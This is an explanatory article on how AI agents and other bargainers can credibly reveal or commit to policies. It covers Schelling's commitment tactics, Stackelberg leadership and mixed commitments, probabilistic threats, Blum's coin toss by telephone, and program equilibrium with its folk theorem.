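# How AI agents can credibly reveal their policies, and what this makes possible in bargaining

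## What an agent can reveal about its policy

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions in every situation it may meet, including how it responds to others. When several agents have a stake in the same result, an agent's policy determines what it does and, so far as the others know the policy, also affects what they do. A seller who knows that a buyer will walk away above a certain price asks for no more than that price. An agent can therefore gain or lose by revealing its policy, provided the others have good reason to believe what it shows them. Economists and strategists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly for people, firms and states. Much of the recent work concerns software agents, whose rules another party might inspect directly.

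### Games and equilibria

Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a game as a set of players, with a set of actions and a payoff function for each. The payoff function assigns a number to every combination of actions, with higher numbers for results the player likes better. This definition also covers games with many moves. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) credits John von Neumann with arguing in 1928 that one can treat any such game as a single simultaneous choice, in which each player picks a plan of action for all observable contingencies. Game theorists call this plan a strategy, and "policy" means much the same.

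A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Myerson gives the usual argument for using equilibria as predictions, which is that if everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would prefer to do something else, and the prediction would fail. But an equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Some equilibria leave room for large Pareto improvements, which are changes in the outcome that make at least one player better off and none worse off.

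The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice and Bob each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her either way, and the same holds for Bob. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both prefer mutual cooperation to it.

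Bargaining has a different structure. In a simple division game, Alice and Bob have a pie of 100 to share, and each names a demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they asked for. If they add up to more, the players fight, which destroys 60 of the pie and leaves each with 20. If Bob demands 40, Alice does best by demanding 60. If he demands 65, she does best by demanding 35, which is still more than the 20 she would get from a fight. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 and gives each player at least 20 is therefore an equilibrium. There are also worse equilibria, in which both demand more than 80 and neither gains by backing down alone, because that would leave them with less than the 20 they get from a fight.

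The Prisoner's Dilemma has a single equilibrium, which both players dislike, while the pie game has many, and the players disagree about which one they want.

### Why "I will demand 60" carries no weight

Suppose Alice tells Bob, before either names a demand, that she will demand 60. If he believes her, he should demand 40. But she wants him to believe her whether or not she means it, so her statement gives him little evidence of what she will do. Bob also knows that if Alice expected him to demand 50, she would do better to demand 50 herself than to insist on 60 and end up with 20. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes the general problem. Within the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, each side would take less rather than walk away, can always retreat, and knows the same is true of the other, so no point in the range is a natural place to stop.

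Economists call messages cheap talk if they bind nobody and sending them has no direct effect on payoffs. Such messages can still be useful, and Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, note that they generally work better the more closely the parties' preferences agree. In the pie game, a remark may also draw both players' attention to one split, which can be enough to make them expect it and play it. Myerson calls this Schelling's focal-point effect. But Bob can also make a remark that points to a different split. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a remark can't produce cooperation this way, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other says or intends.

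Schelling's answer was that a bargainer who wants others to believe a claim should make it true. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. He would now lose over $1,000 overall at any higher price, so he will refuse, and he only needs to show the seller the contract. Alice can do the same with the pie. Suppose she forfeits 50 whenever she demands less than 60. If Bob demands 50, demanding 50 herself would leave her with nothing, while a fight would leave her with 20. Once Bob has seen the bet, his best demand is therefore 40.

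An agent makes a commitment, in this sense, when it restricts its own future behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) specifies that going back on it must be impossible or costly to the agent. Burning one's boats removes an option, while Alice's bet only makes some options expensive. The paper calls a commitment credible when others believe that the agent will follow through. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems requires that others have reason to believe this. The second definition is stricter, because others can believe a bluff without good reason, and it is more useful here.

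Schelling pointed out weaknesses in his device. The seller of the house can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. Both sides may also be able to use the same tactic. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. Whoever says them first wins if the two sides bargain face to face, but if they bargain by letter, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving them with incompatible positions and no sale. Real commitments are usually less binding. A union leadership that stirs up its members to expect $2 makes it hard for itself to settle for $1.60, but nobody can say exactly how hard. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) formally models commitments that a player can back out of at a penalty. The players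 either agree at once on compatible demands or hold out with incompatible ones until one of them accepts the penalty and concedes.

### Policies, commitments and private facts

Alice's bet changes her policy and then reveals the change to Bob. These steps are separate, and an agent may need only one. Either step is easy to confuse with disclosing private facts, such as the agent's strength or costs, from which others can infer what it might do.

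Sometimes an agent already has the policy it needs and only has to reveal it. On Schelling's account, someone who threatens to fight if attacked, and who would in fact fight, is only communicating his incentives, and both sides are better off if the threat deters the attack. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The Effective Altruism Foundation points out that people in experiments typically reject unfair splits. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a proposer who knew this would offer next to nothing. A responder who would reject an unfair split only needs the proposer to know that, and doesn't need a bet or a contract.

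An agent needs to bind itself when it would otherwise have no reason to do what it says. One of Schelling's examples is a driver who threatens to ram any car that does not give way, but would rather not carry out the threat, either beforehand or afterwards. Such an agent first has to acquire the policy, and it gains nothing if nobody finds out. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated, a commitment about as firm as any state has made. Leskelä remarks in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that the Soviet leadership inexplicably told outsiders little about it. Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short 1993 retrospective, that ancient enemies exchanged both hostages and spies. The hostages gave each side a new reason to behave, and the spies passed on authentic information.

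An agent can also prove a private fact without revealing its policy. Suppose Alice is stronger than Bob thinks, and a fight would leave her with 45 instead of 20. If she can prove this, as a firm proves its costs by opening audited books, Bob learns that he cannot succeed in demanding more than 55. He does not learn whether she will demand 50, 60 or 80, and she has not committed to anything.

Private information and the inability to commit call for different remedies. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda cites both as standard explanations of why rational parties go to war: they cannot commit to a peaceful settlement, or they hold private information that makes each of them optimistic and that each has an incentive to misrepresent. The Prisoner's Dilemma involves no private information, and Dafoe and colleagues conclude that no amount of better communication helps there, but that a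 conditional commitment does. If Alice can bind herself to cooperate if and only if Bob cooperates, Bob gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so he cooperates. If she promised to cooperate unconditionally, he would get 5 for defecting. In less simple cases the two problems tend to occur together, and solving one can sometimes substitute for solving the other.

To reveal its policy, an agent usually also has to be bound to it in some way. If Alice shows Bob a program that demands 60 but can replace it before the game starts, Bob learns only what she will do if she doesn't change her mind.

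### Five kinds of statement

An agent can reveal anything from a single action to its whole policy. Five kinds of statement have received most of the attention, and an agent can make all of them in the pie game.

- **"I do A."** Alice shows that she will demand 60 whatever happens. Bob's best reply is 40.
- **"I do A if the coin falls heads."** Alice shows that she will demand 60 on heads and 40 on tails, using a coin that both players can see and neither can influence. Bob's best reply is to demand 40 on heads and 60 on tails, so that each expects 50 and they never fight.
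- **"I do A if your policy is such and such."** Alice shows that she will demand 50 if Bob's policy never asks for more than 50, and 80 otherwise. Bob gets 50 by adopting a policy of demanding 50. Any greedier policy ends in a fight and gives him 20.
- **"Here is my whole policy."** Alice hands over the program that will choose her demand. Bob can work out what it would do against every program he might send in reply, including cases that Alice never thought to mention. Game theorists study this as a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's.
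- **"I play this game as I would have played that one."** Suppose that an arbitrator offers to settle clashes at a cost of 10 instead of 60, leaving each player with 45. Alice shows that under arbitration she will make exactly the demand she would have made under the threat of a fight. If Bob shows the same, compatible demands give the same results as before, and a clash now pays each of them 45 where it used to pay 20.

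The last statement is the least familiar and perhaps the hardest to believe. Once a clash does so little harm, Alice has a strong reason to become greedier, and Bob will suspect that she has done so. The statement is appealing because the two don't need to agree on who deserves what. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies the same idea to threats. It describes attempts to make an AI agent respond to a substitute threat just as it would to the original, and notes that the arrangement works only if it is credible.

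### Commitment ability in people, states and software

Leskelä defines commitment ability broadly enough to cover all five. An agent has this ability if it can bring others to expect the same conduct from it, now and later, as it expects from itself or really intends. These expectations can be probabilistic or conditional. If Alice gets Bob to believe correctly that she will demand 60 with 70% probability, or that she will demand 50 from anyone who also demands 50, she has succeeded as fully as if she had convinced him of a fixed demand. Commitment in the everyday sense of binding oneself is one way to do this. Leskelä calls devices for binding oneself commitment mechanisms, and gives the example of a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel.

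Leskelä admits that the definition allows some cases that go against its spirit. An agent might describe its own behaviour accurately but not mention a process it started earlier. For example, Alice could truthfully show that she will demand 50 without revealing that she has already hired someone to take part of Bob's share afterwards. But Leskelä thinks it would be impossibly strict to require that an agent hide no relevant fact about the world.

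People and states have never been especially good at this. Schelling thought it remarkable that neither has a simple, universal way to make commitments of the kind he described. They have to rely on whatever laws, audiences or reputations are available. States also have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. According to Leskelä, standard theories of international relations treat this as a main reason why conflict is so hard to avoid indefinitely.

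Software agents differ from people in ways that might help them reveal their policies. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, stress that one party can read another agent's code, copy the agent, and simulate it to see what it would do. The agent may be unable to tell that it is being simulated, which would make its behaviour better evidence than a person's behaviour in a rehearsal. Hammond and colleagues add that an AI system could commit to erasing private information after using it, whereas people and organisations cannot reliably forget at will. An agent that trusts such a promise can disclose more. Software can also carry out instructions with far more complicated conditions than a human negotiator could stick to, so people might use AI agents as commitment devices.

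AI systems may not be transparent enough to reveal their policies to one another. Leskelä observes that people in early discussions pictured AI systems with elegant designs that others could read, while current methods produce large, messy systems that may be about as opaque to one another as human brains are. Humans at least share an evolutionary history and adaptations for living together. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda notes that a person's visible anger at a low offer is some evidence that she will refuse it, and that AI systems have no such evolved signals. Leskelä suggests that AI systems could become more transparent over time. Early advanced systems might be poor at making commitments despite their other abilities, but if transparency brought enough gains from trade, they or their successors would have a reason to rebuild themselves in a more readable form.

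## Committing to an action or to a coin toss

An agent can reveal one fixed action even if others cannot read its full policy. Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed this case in 1934 for two firms that choose how much to produce. If one firm (the leader) fixes its quantity first, and the other (the follower) sees it before choosing its own, the leader can do much better than if they chose at the same time. According to Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016), the leader must be unable to backtrack, and the follower must see the commitment before moving.

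### One action, or a distribution over actions

Conitzer and Sandholm used the following game in their 2006 work on computing the best strategy to commit to. Alice chooses the row and Bob the column, and Alice's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If they choose at the same time, Alice gets 1 more from Up than from Down whatever Bob does. Bob expects her to play Up and chooses Left, so she gets 2. If she commits to Down and Bob sees the commitment, he chooses Right and she gets 3. Merely announcing Down would be cheap talk, since she would still do better by playing Up.

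Alice does better still by committing to a fair coin toss. Suppose she commits to playing Down with probability q and Up otherwise, and Bob has to choose before he learns which it will be. Left gives him 1 − q on average and Right gives him q, so Right is at least as good for him once q reaches one half. As long as he chooses Right, Alice gets 4 from Up and 3 from Down, or 4 − q on average, so she wants the lowest q at which he still chooses Right. At one half she gets 3.5. Committing to Down outright gives Bob a stronger reason to choose Right than he needs, and Alice gets only 3.

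When q is exactly one half, Bob is indifferent, and the calculation assumes that he does what Alice prefers. The usual solution concept, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, includes this assumption. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) defines it as an equilibrium in which the leader chooses the distribution over her actions that gives her the highest expected payoff, given that the follower picks whichever of his best replies is best for her. Alice can get almost as much without the assumption. If q is 0.51, Bob strictly prefers Right and she still gets 3.49.

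Bob must choose before he sees how the coin lands. If Alice tossed the coin first and then showed him the action she was bound to, he would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and she would average only 2.5. More generally, Conitzer points out that committing to a distribution can beat committing to the best single action, but choosing at random which action to commit to never does.

In a two-player game, being able to commit to a distribution also protects the leader from losing by going first. As *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) explains, she can commit to the strategy she would have used in her favourite Nash equilibrium, and so secure at least that equilibrium's payoff. Committing to a single action doesn't guarantee this. Suppose Alice and Bob each show one side of a penny, and Alice wins 1 if the sides match and loses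 1 if they don't. If she commits to heads, Bob shows tails and she loses. If she commits to a fair coin toss, she averages 0, as she would in equilibrium.

In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved a stronger result, which is the main theorem on the subject. Because a game may have several equilibria, they compare sets of payoffs. They find that the leader's payoffs are at least as high as those she could get in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only his or her own part, and neither player gains by disobeying. So being able to commit is at least as good for Alice as having such a mediator. Most of their conclusions don't hold with three or more players.

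The best distribution is also easy to find. An algorithm can compute, for each of Bob's actions, the most Alice could get from a distribution to which that action is a best reply, and then pick the highest result. In the game above, she can get at most 2 when Bob plays Left and at most 3.5 when he plays Right. Each of these calculations is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* combines them into a single linear program, which also yields an easy proof of von Stengel and Zamir's result. Conitzer notes that nobody knows a comparably fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria.

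### Threats with a probability attached

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling asks whether threats too can work better when they are not certain to be carried out. Suppose Alice wants a concession that would leave her 10 better off and Bob 10 worse off. In a conflict, each would lose 100. If Bob refuses and Alice does nothing, both get 0, so she would not start a conflict unless she had committed herself to it.

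If she binds herself to fight whenever Bob refuses, he concedes, because he loses 10 by conceding and 100 in a fight. This threat is much larger than it has to be. If she instead binds herself to fight with probability p when he refuses, his expected loss from refusing is 100p, so conceding is better for him whenever p is above 0.1.

A larger threat than necessary hurts Alice only if it fails, because she never has to carry out a threat that succeeds. In the game with Up and Down, by contrast, too much weight on Down lowered her payoff every time, because she had to play it. Schelling's reason for scaling threats down is that they can fail. Alice may have misjudged how much Bob minds a conflict, or her message may not have reached him. He may already have committed himself to refusing, or he may be unable to comply. If r is the chance that he refuses for any such reason, Alice expects 10(1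 − r) − 100pr. The threat is worth making only if this is positive, which requires r to be below 1/(1 + 10p).

| Probability of conflict after a refusal | Highest chance of refusal at which the threat pays | Alice's expected payoff if the chance of refusal is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | about 48% | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | about 17% | −2 |
| 1 | about 9% | −12 |

If the target has a one in five chance of refusing regardless, a threat that is certain to be carried out is a bad idea, but one carried out with probability 0.11 is a good idea.

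The calculation assumes that r is the same whatever p Alice chooses. Schelling calls this assumption somewhat special, and illustrates it with burglars who steal for money and respond to the risk of prison, and others who steal for fun and don't. If burglars' attitudes varied smoothly instead, every increase in the risk would deter a few more of them, and Alice might do better with a probability well above 0.1. Schelling also points out that an 11% chance of losing 100 is substantially the same threat as a certain loss of 11. Randomising therefore helps when the only punishment available is large and can't be scaled down.

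The risk of accidents is another reason for Alice to keep the probability p of her threat low. A watchdog that reliably bites intruders may also bite visitors. Suppose that, even if Bob is willing to comply, the chance that Alice's threat goes off by mistake is a fixed fraction of p. By Schelling's formula, a threat with p = 1 is then worth making only if that fraction is below about 9%, while a threat with p = 0.11 is worth making up to about 83%.

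In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun, and the driver speeds up until a fatal crash is a real possibility and demands that the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. The driver could not credibly promise to crash on purpose, but he doesn't need to, because at that speed he no longer fully controls whether they crash. Schelling calls this tactic "the threat that leaves something to chance". The driver also bears the risk until the hitchhiker complies, so the tactic works only if a moderate risk is available. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to skid at sixty, the driver would have no reason to reach that speed, and the hitchhiker would know it.

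### Making the toss checkable

A probability that exists only in Alice's policy is harder to show than the speed of a car, which the hitchhiker can see. If Bob refuses and Alice does not fight, he cannot tell whether her threat was empty or she had a 0.11 probability of fighting. If she does fight, the probability may have been 0.11 or 1. Repetition helps only slowly, since an honest Alice would get through 20 refusals without a single fight about 10% of the time. She also has a motive to cheat, because once Bob has refused she would rather not fight, just as she would rather play Up whichever way her coin landed.

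Alice can solve this by committing to a fixed rule that turns a public draw into an action, such as "Up on heads, Down on tails". Both players must be able to observe the draw, and neither can be able to bias it. Bob then knows the probability in advance, because it is a property of the coin. After a single round, he can check whether Alice followed the rule, and so can a court or anyone else who holds a deposit from her. An official lottery would work if the draw takes place after Bob has chosen. Programs that decide what to do by simulating each other can also use this kind of shared randomness.

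Two parties who trust no outside source can also make a fair coin between them. The computer scientist Manuel Blum showed how in 1981, with the example of a divorced couple who want to settle by telephone who gets the car. His own construction uses number theory. A common later version relies on a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

1. Alice picks heads or tails at random and adds a long random string. She puts both through the function and sends Bob the result.
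2. Bob cannot tell from the result what she picked. He picks heads or tails himself and tells her.
3. Alice reveals her pick and the string.
4. Bob puts them through the same function and checks that he gets what she sent him in the first step.
5. If the two picks match, the coin counts as heads. If they differ, it counts as tails.

The string prevents Bob from finding Alice's pick by trying both possibilities. Alice cannot change her pick after hearing his, provided the function also makes it practically impossible to find a second input with the same result. If at least one of them picks at random, the coin is fair whatever the other does. The same method works for other probabilities. For a threat carried out with probability 0.11, each player picks a number from 0 to 99, and they fight if the last two digits of the sum are below 11.

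The protocol has a weak point after the second step, when Alice knows the result and Bob doesn't. If she dislikes it, she can hang up and claim the line failed. If they then start again, and she quits at most once, her chance of getting the result she wants rises from 1/2 to 3/4. With unlimited restarts, she is certain to get it. They can remove this incentive by agreeing that Alice loses if she fails to reveal, but then she also loses when the line really fails.

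That rule works for a car, because whenever Alice or Bob wants to cancel the toss, the other wants it to stand. It works less well for a threat, because neither wants a fight after a refusal, so neither has a reason to insist on one if the draw requires it. The protocol can still prove that the draw was fair, but Alice must be made to act on it by something that she and Bob cannot agree to cancel. Schelling's house buyer had the same problem, because the third party could agree to cancel his bet.

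### When the follower may misread the leader

So far Bob has seen Alice's commitment perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage. In the game with Up and Down, suppose that Alice moves first, Bob misreads her move 1% of the time, and both are certain she will play Down. If Bob seems to see Up, he concludes that he has misread it and chooses Right anyway. But if he chooses Right whatever he sees, Alice can play Up and get 4, so she will not play Down. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is the one they would have had without commitment, in which Alice plays Up, Bob plays Left, and Alice gets 2. Any error rate above zero has the same effect.

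Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on leaving out equilibria in which the players randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has such an equilibrium with an outcome close to the one under perfect observation. Huck and Müller give formulas in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998) that apply to Alice and Bob, because their leader's payoffs are exactly 1.6 times Alice's and their follower has the same best replies as Bob. If Bob misreads with probability e, Alice plays Down with probability 1 − e. Bob always chooses Right when he sees Down, and does so with probability (1 − 4e)/(2 − 4e) when he sees Up.

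With an error rate of 1%, Alice plays Down 99% of the time, and Bob answers an apparent Up with Right 49% of the time. Because Alice plays Up 1% of the time, an apparent Up is as likely to be genuine as to be a mistake, so Bob has a reason to respond to it. The threat of that response keeps Alice playing Down most of the time. She gets 2.99 on average, almost the 3 she would get from a perfectly visible commitment to Down. Van Damme and Hurkens add that their theory for choosing among equilibria, assembled from two earlier theories, selects this equilibrium.

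Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on economics students. In each of three groups, 20 leaders and 20 followers played five rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice. When followers saw the wrong move 1% of the time, 13 of the 20 leaders chose the counterpart of Down in the first round and 19 did in the fifth. With a 10% error rate, the number rose from 7 to 14. The first-round result at 10% looks rather like Bagwell's prediction, but the leaders moved away from it as they gained experience. When followers saw the leader's move perfectly, the number went from 15 to 14, which Huck and Müller attributed partly to boredom.

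These are small groups playing for modest sums, and learning theory supports the reply less than the students' play did. In *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, Schlag and Oechssler (2001) found that almost all of a wide variety of evolutionary and learning processes allow the outcome of the noisy game in which the leader has no advantage. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, studied games with more players. They showed that, leaving aside games with special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation always approximately survives small noise, though not necessarily the one a particular leader wants.

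A small cost of observing a commitment can reduce its value as much as noise can. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that, in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a little to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if he could not observe her. If Bob is certain that Alice has committed to Down, he won't pay to check, and if he won't check, she has no reason to commit to it. Commitment regains its value in models where players are boundedly rational, for example where they sometimes make mistakes. Alice therefore has good reason to make her commitment easy to inspect as well as hard to misread.

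### Why players who expect to win refuse a coin toss

Alice and Bob can also agree to let one coin decide for both of them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs:

| | Bob dares | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
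| **Alice swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

On heads Alice dares and Bob swerves, and on tails they do the reverse. Each expects 3, and they never crash. Neither gains by deviating after the toss, because the driver assigned to swerve would get −9 instead of 1 by daring, and the driver assigned to dare would get 3 instead of 5 by swerving. So this toss, unlike Alice's coin in the earlier game, needs no penalty to enforce it. Both drivers also do better than in the equilibrium where each independently dares with probability 1/6, which gives each about 2.67 and leads to a crash once in 36 games on average.

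Even so, they may not agree to the coin toss. If Alice expects to dare while Bob swerves, she expects 5 without the coin and 3 with it. Bob may expect the opposite and refuse for the same reason. A driver who plans to dare prefers not to use the coin if she thinks the other is more than 6/7 (about 86%) likely to swerve. If both are that confident, they refuse the coin, both dare, and each gets −9.

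Weighting the coin doesn't help them. If it favours Alice 70 to 30, she expects 3.8 and Bob expects 2.2, and their expected payoffs add up to 6 with any other weighting too. If each driver expects 5 without the coin, no weighting can satisfy both, because they would need 10 between them. At least one of them is wrong, but the coin gives neither a reason to change their expectation. Asking them what they expect may not help either, since each has a reason to claim that they expect to win. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore look for agreements that leave both players better off, whatever each expected to happen without one.

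## Disclosing the whole policy and answering the other's

Alice can often get more from a commitment that depends on Bob's than from committing to a fixed action or a coin toss. Shops make such commitments when they advertise that they will match any competitor's price. A shop then can't win customers by cutting its price, because the other shops' prices fall too. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) cites earlier work showing that under such promises, the monopoly price is each seller's best choice whatever the others do.

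### When both commitments are conditional

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate if and only if Bob cooperates works well for Alice as long as Bob chooses an ordinary action. If Bob makes the same promise, the two promises no longer determine what happens, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with them. If Alice instead promises to match Bob's action and Bob promises to do the opposite of hers, no pair of actions keeps both promises. In a commercial example from Kalai and colleagues, two shops each offer a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so each price would have to be $50 lower than the other.

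The same circularity can arise in software. J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) considers a program that simulates its opponent to predict its move. If the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program ever finishes.

The circle disappears if each player's commitment responds to the other's commitment rather than to the resulting action. Suppose two shops each post a price of $500 and promise to sell at $50 below the other's posted price. Both then sell at $450. Each shop can calculate its selling price from the other's posted price, so neither has to wait for the other's calculation. In 1971, Nigel Howard had tried a different solution, an infinite hierarchy of commitments in which each level responds to the one below. Kalai and colleagues suspect that it found few applications because it was complex.

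### The program game

A program game applies this idea to software. It starts from an ordinary game, the base game, with payoff functions u1 for Alice and u2 for Bob. Alice submits a program p1 and Bob submits a program p2, and neither sees the other's program before submitting. Each program then receives the text of the other as its input and chooses an action in the base game. Alice's action is p1(p2) and Bob's is p2(p1), so their payoffs are:

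- Alice: u1(p1(p2), p2(p1))
- Bob: u2(p1(p2), p2(p1))

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player can get a higher payoff by replacing only their own. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

The definition only makes sense if every program halts and produces an action. Duclaux and colleagues therefore allow only programs that halt against every other program in the permitted set. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) used a simple language without loops and assumed that a player who submits a faulty program gets a very bad payoff.

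Tennenholtz's paper gave the concept its name, but the idea is older. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing it and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. Howard learned just before his paper went to press that Preston McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Conitzer and Oesterheld also name Ariel Rubinstein, who described the central example in 1998.

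### A program that cooperates only with its copy

That example is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When Alice and Bob both submit it, the texts match and each gets 3. Suppose Bob keeps this program and Alice considers changing hers.

| Alice submits | Her program's action | Bob's program's action | Alice gets |
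|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of Bob's program | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| A different program that defects against Bob's | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| A different program that cooperates with Bob's | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |

A program that randomises gets her something between 0 and 1. To get 5, she would need Bob's program to cooperate while hers defects, but his program cooperates only with a copy of itself, which also cooperates. So Alice can't gain by deviating, and by the same reasoning neither can Bob. Defecting is still better for Alice against any fixed action of Bob's, but she is now choosing a program, and changing it also changes Bob's action.

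The program has to recognise its own text, but it cannot contain a complete copy of that text along with other instructions. Tennenholtz gives each program access to its own file. Howard showed that a program can do this without that access. His algorithm consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. It checks that the first part of the other program's text matches the quotation, and that the rest is the same quotation in quotation marks. He included a working version in 37 lines of BASIC.

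Howard also imagined a tournament in which five copies of this program and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. With Alice and Bob's payoffs, each program that always defects scores 9, and each copy scores 17, because it scores 3 against each of the other four copies.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues point out. If Bob submits a program that always defects, no program can get Alice more than 1. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, experiments with standard learning algorithms in program games have ended up at mutual defection, so learning agents may not find a better equilibrium even when one exists.

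### A folk theorem for programs

The same method works in many games besides the Prisoner's Dilemma. The result depends on each player's threat point, which is the highest payoff the player can get when the others try to keep it as low as possible. Alice's threat point is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because she can still defect if Bob defects. It is 20 in the pie game, because if Bob demands the whole pie, her best reply is to fight.

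Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome of the base game that gives every player at least their threat point. The outcome may involve randomising, as long as the players randomise independently. For two players, the proof goes as follows:

1. Choose a target, which is an action for Alice and an action for Bob. In the pie game, the target might be that Alice demands 60 and Bob demands 40.
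2. Find a punishment for each player, which is an action by the other that holds the player to their threat point. In the pie game, demanding 100 does this.
3. Write one program that contains the target and both punishments. The program knows which player it is acting for, so the same text can demand 60 for Alice and 40 for Bob.
4. If the other program is an exact copy, the program plays its part of the target. If not, it plays the punishment.

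If both players submit this program, they reach the target. If Bob switches to any other program, Alice's program punishes him, and he gets at most 20. The target gives him 40, so he has no reason to switch.

An equilibrium can't give a player less than the threat point either. Alice could always submit a program that ignores Bob's and plays safe. In the pie game, a program that always demands 80 gets her at least 20.

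Game theorists call results of this form folk theorems. The original ones concern games that the same players repeat many times, where players punish a deviation in later rounds. Here a single round is enough, because the punishing program reads the deviation before it acts.

Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem allows many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. For example, Bob could always cooperate while Alice cooperates with probability 1/3. On average, Alice gets about 4.33 and Bob gets 1, which equals his threat point, so this is also a program equilibrium. Once the players can submit programs, they also have to settle how to divide the gains from cooperating.

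### Commitment devices without source code

Conditional commitments can be made without software. Kalai and colleagues define a commitment device as anything that chooses an action for its owner in response to the other player's device. Their model needs only a list of devices for each player and a table of what each device does against each of the other player's. It doesn't specify how devices recognise one another, so a device could be a program that reads source code or a lawyer who knows other lawyers by reputation.

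In their example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each of them can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one, or act alone. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs used above, if Bob hires a flexible lawyer, Alice gets 3 by doing the same. She gets 1 if she hires a tough lawyer or is aggressive on her own, and 0 if she cooperates on her own. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to hire flexible lawyers. Unlike identical programs, the two lawyers can differ in everything except how they treat other lawyers. But lawyers must be able to tell who is flexible, since a tough lawyer who passed for a flexible one would win 5 for his client.

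The model also lets each player decline to commit and simply pick an action. The other player's device cannot react to which action that player picks.

With suitable devices, the players can reach more outcomes than in Tennenholtz's theorem, because the devices can randomise jointly. Suppose Alice and Bob can each fight or give way. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both give way. When two programs randomise independently, the best equal result is 3.125 each, which they get by each fighting with probability 5/8. Kalai and colleagues report the same figure for a variant of this game. If a shared coin flip decided who gives way, each would get 5 on average.

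Their devices produce such a coin without an outside source. Each player submits a description of a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two descriptions match, the devices add the numbers to make a fair draw, as in Blum's coin toss by telephone, and the draw decides the outcome. The loser would rather fight than give way, but has already left the choice to the device. If the descriptions differ, both players carry out their fallback actions, which in equilibrium are punishments. The players can therefore achieve any average payoffs that a lottery over outcomes could give, provided each gets at least their threat-point payoff.

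### Too many equilibria in bargaining

In the pie game, the folk theorem covers every split that gives each player at least 20. If demands are whole numbers, this includes 61 ways to divide the full pie, from 20–80 to 80–20. A more destructive fight would widen the range, and if a fight destroyed the whole pie, all 101 splits would qualify.

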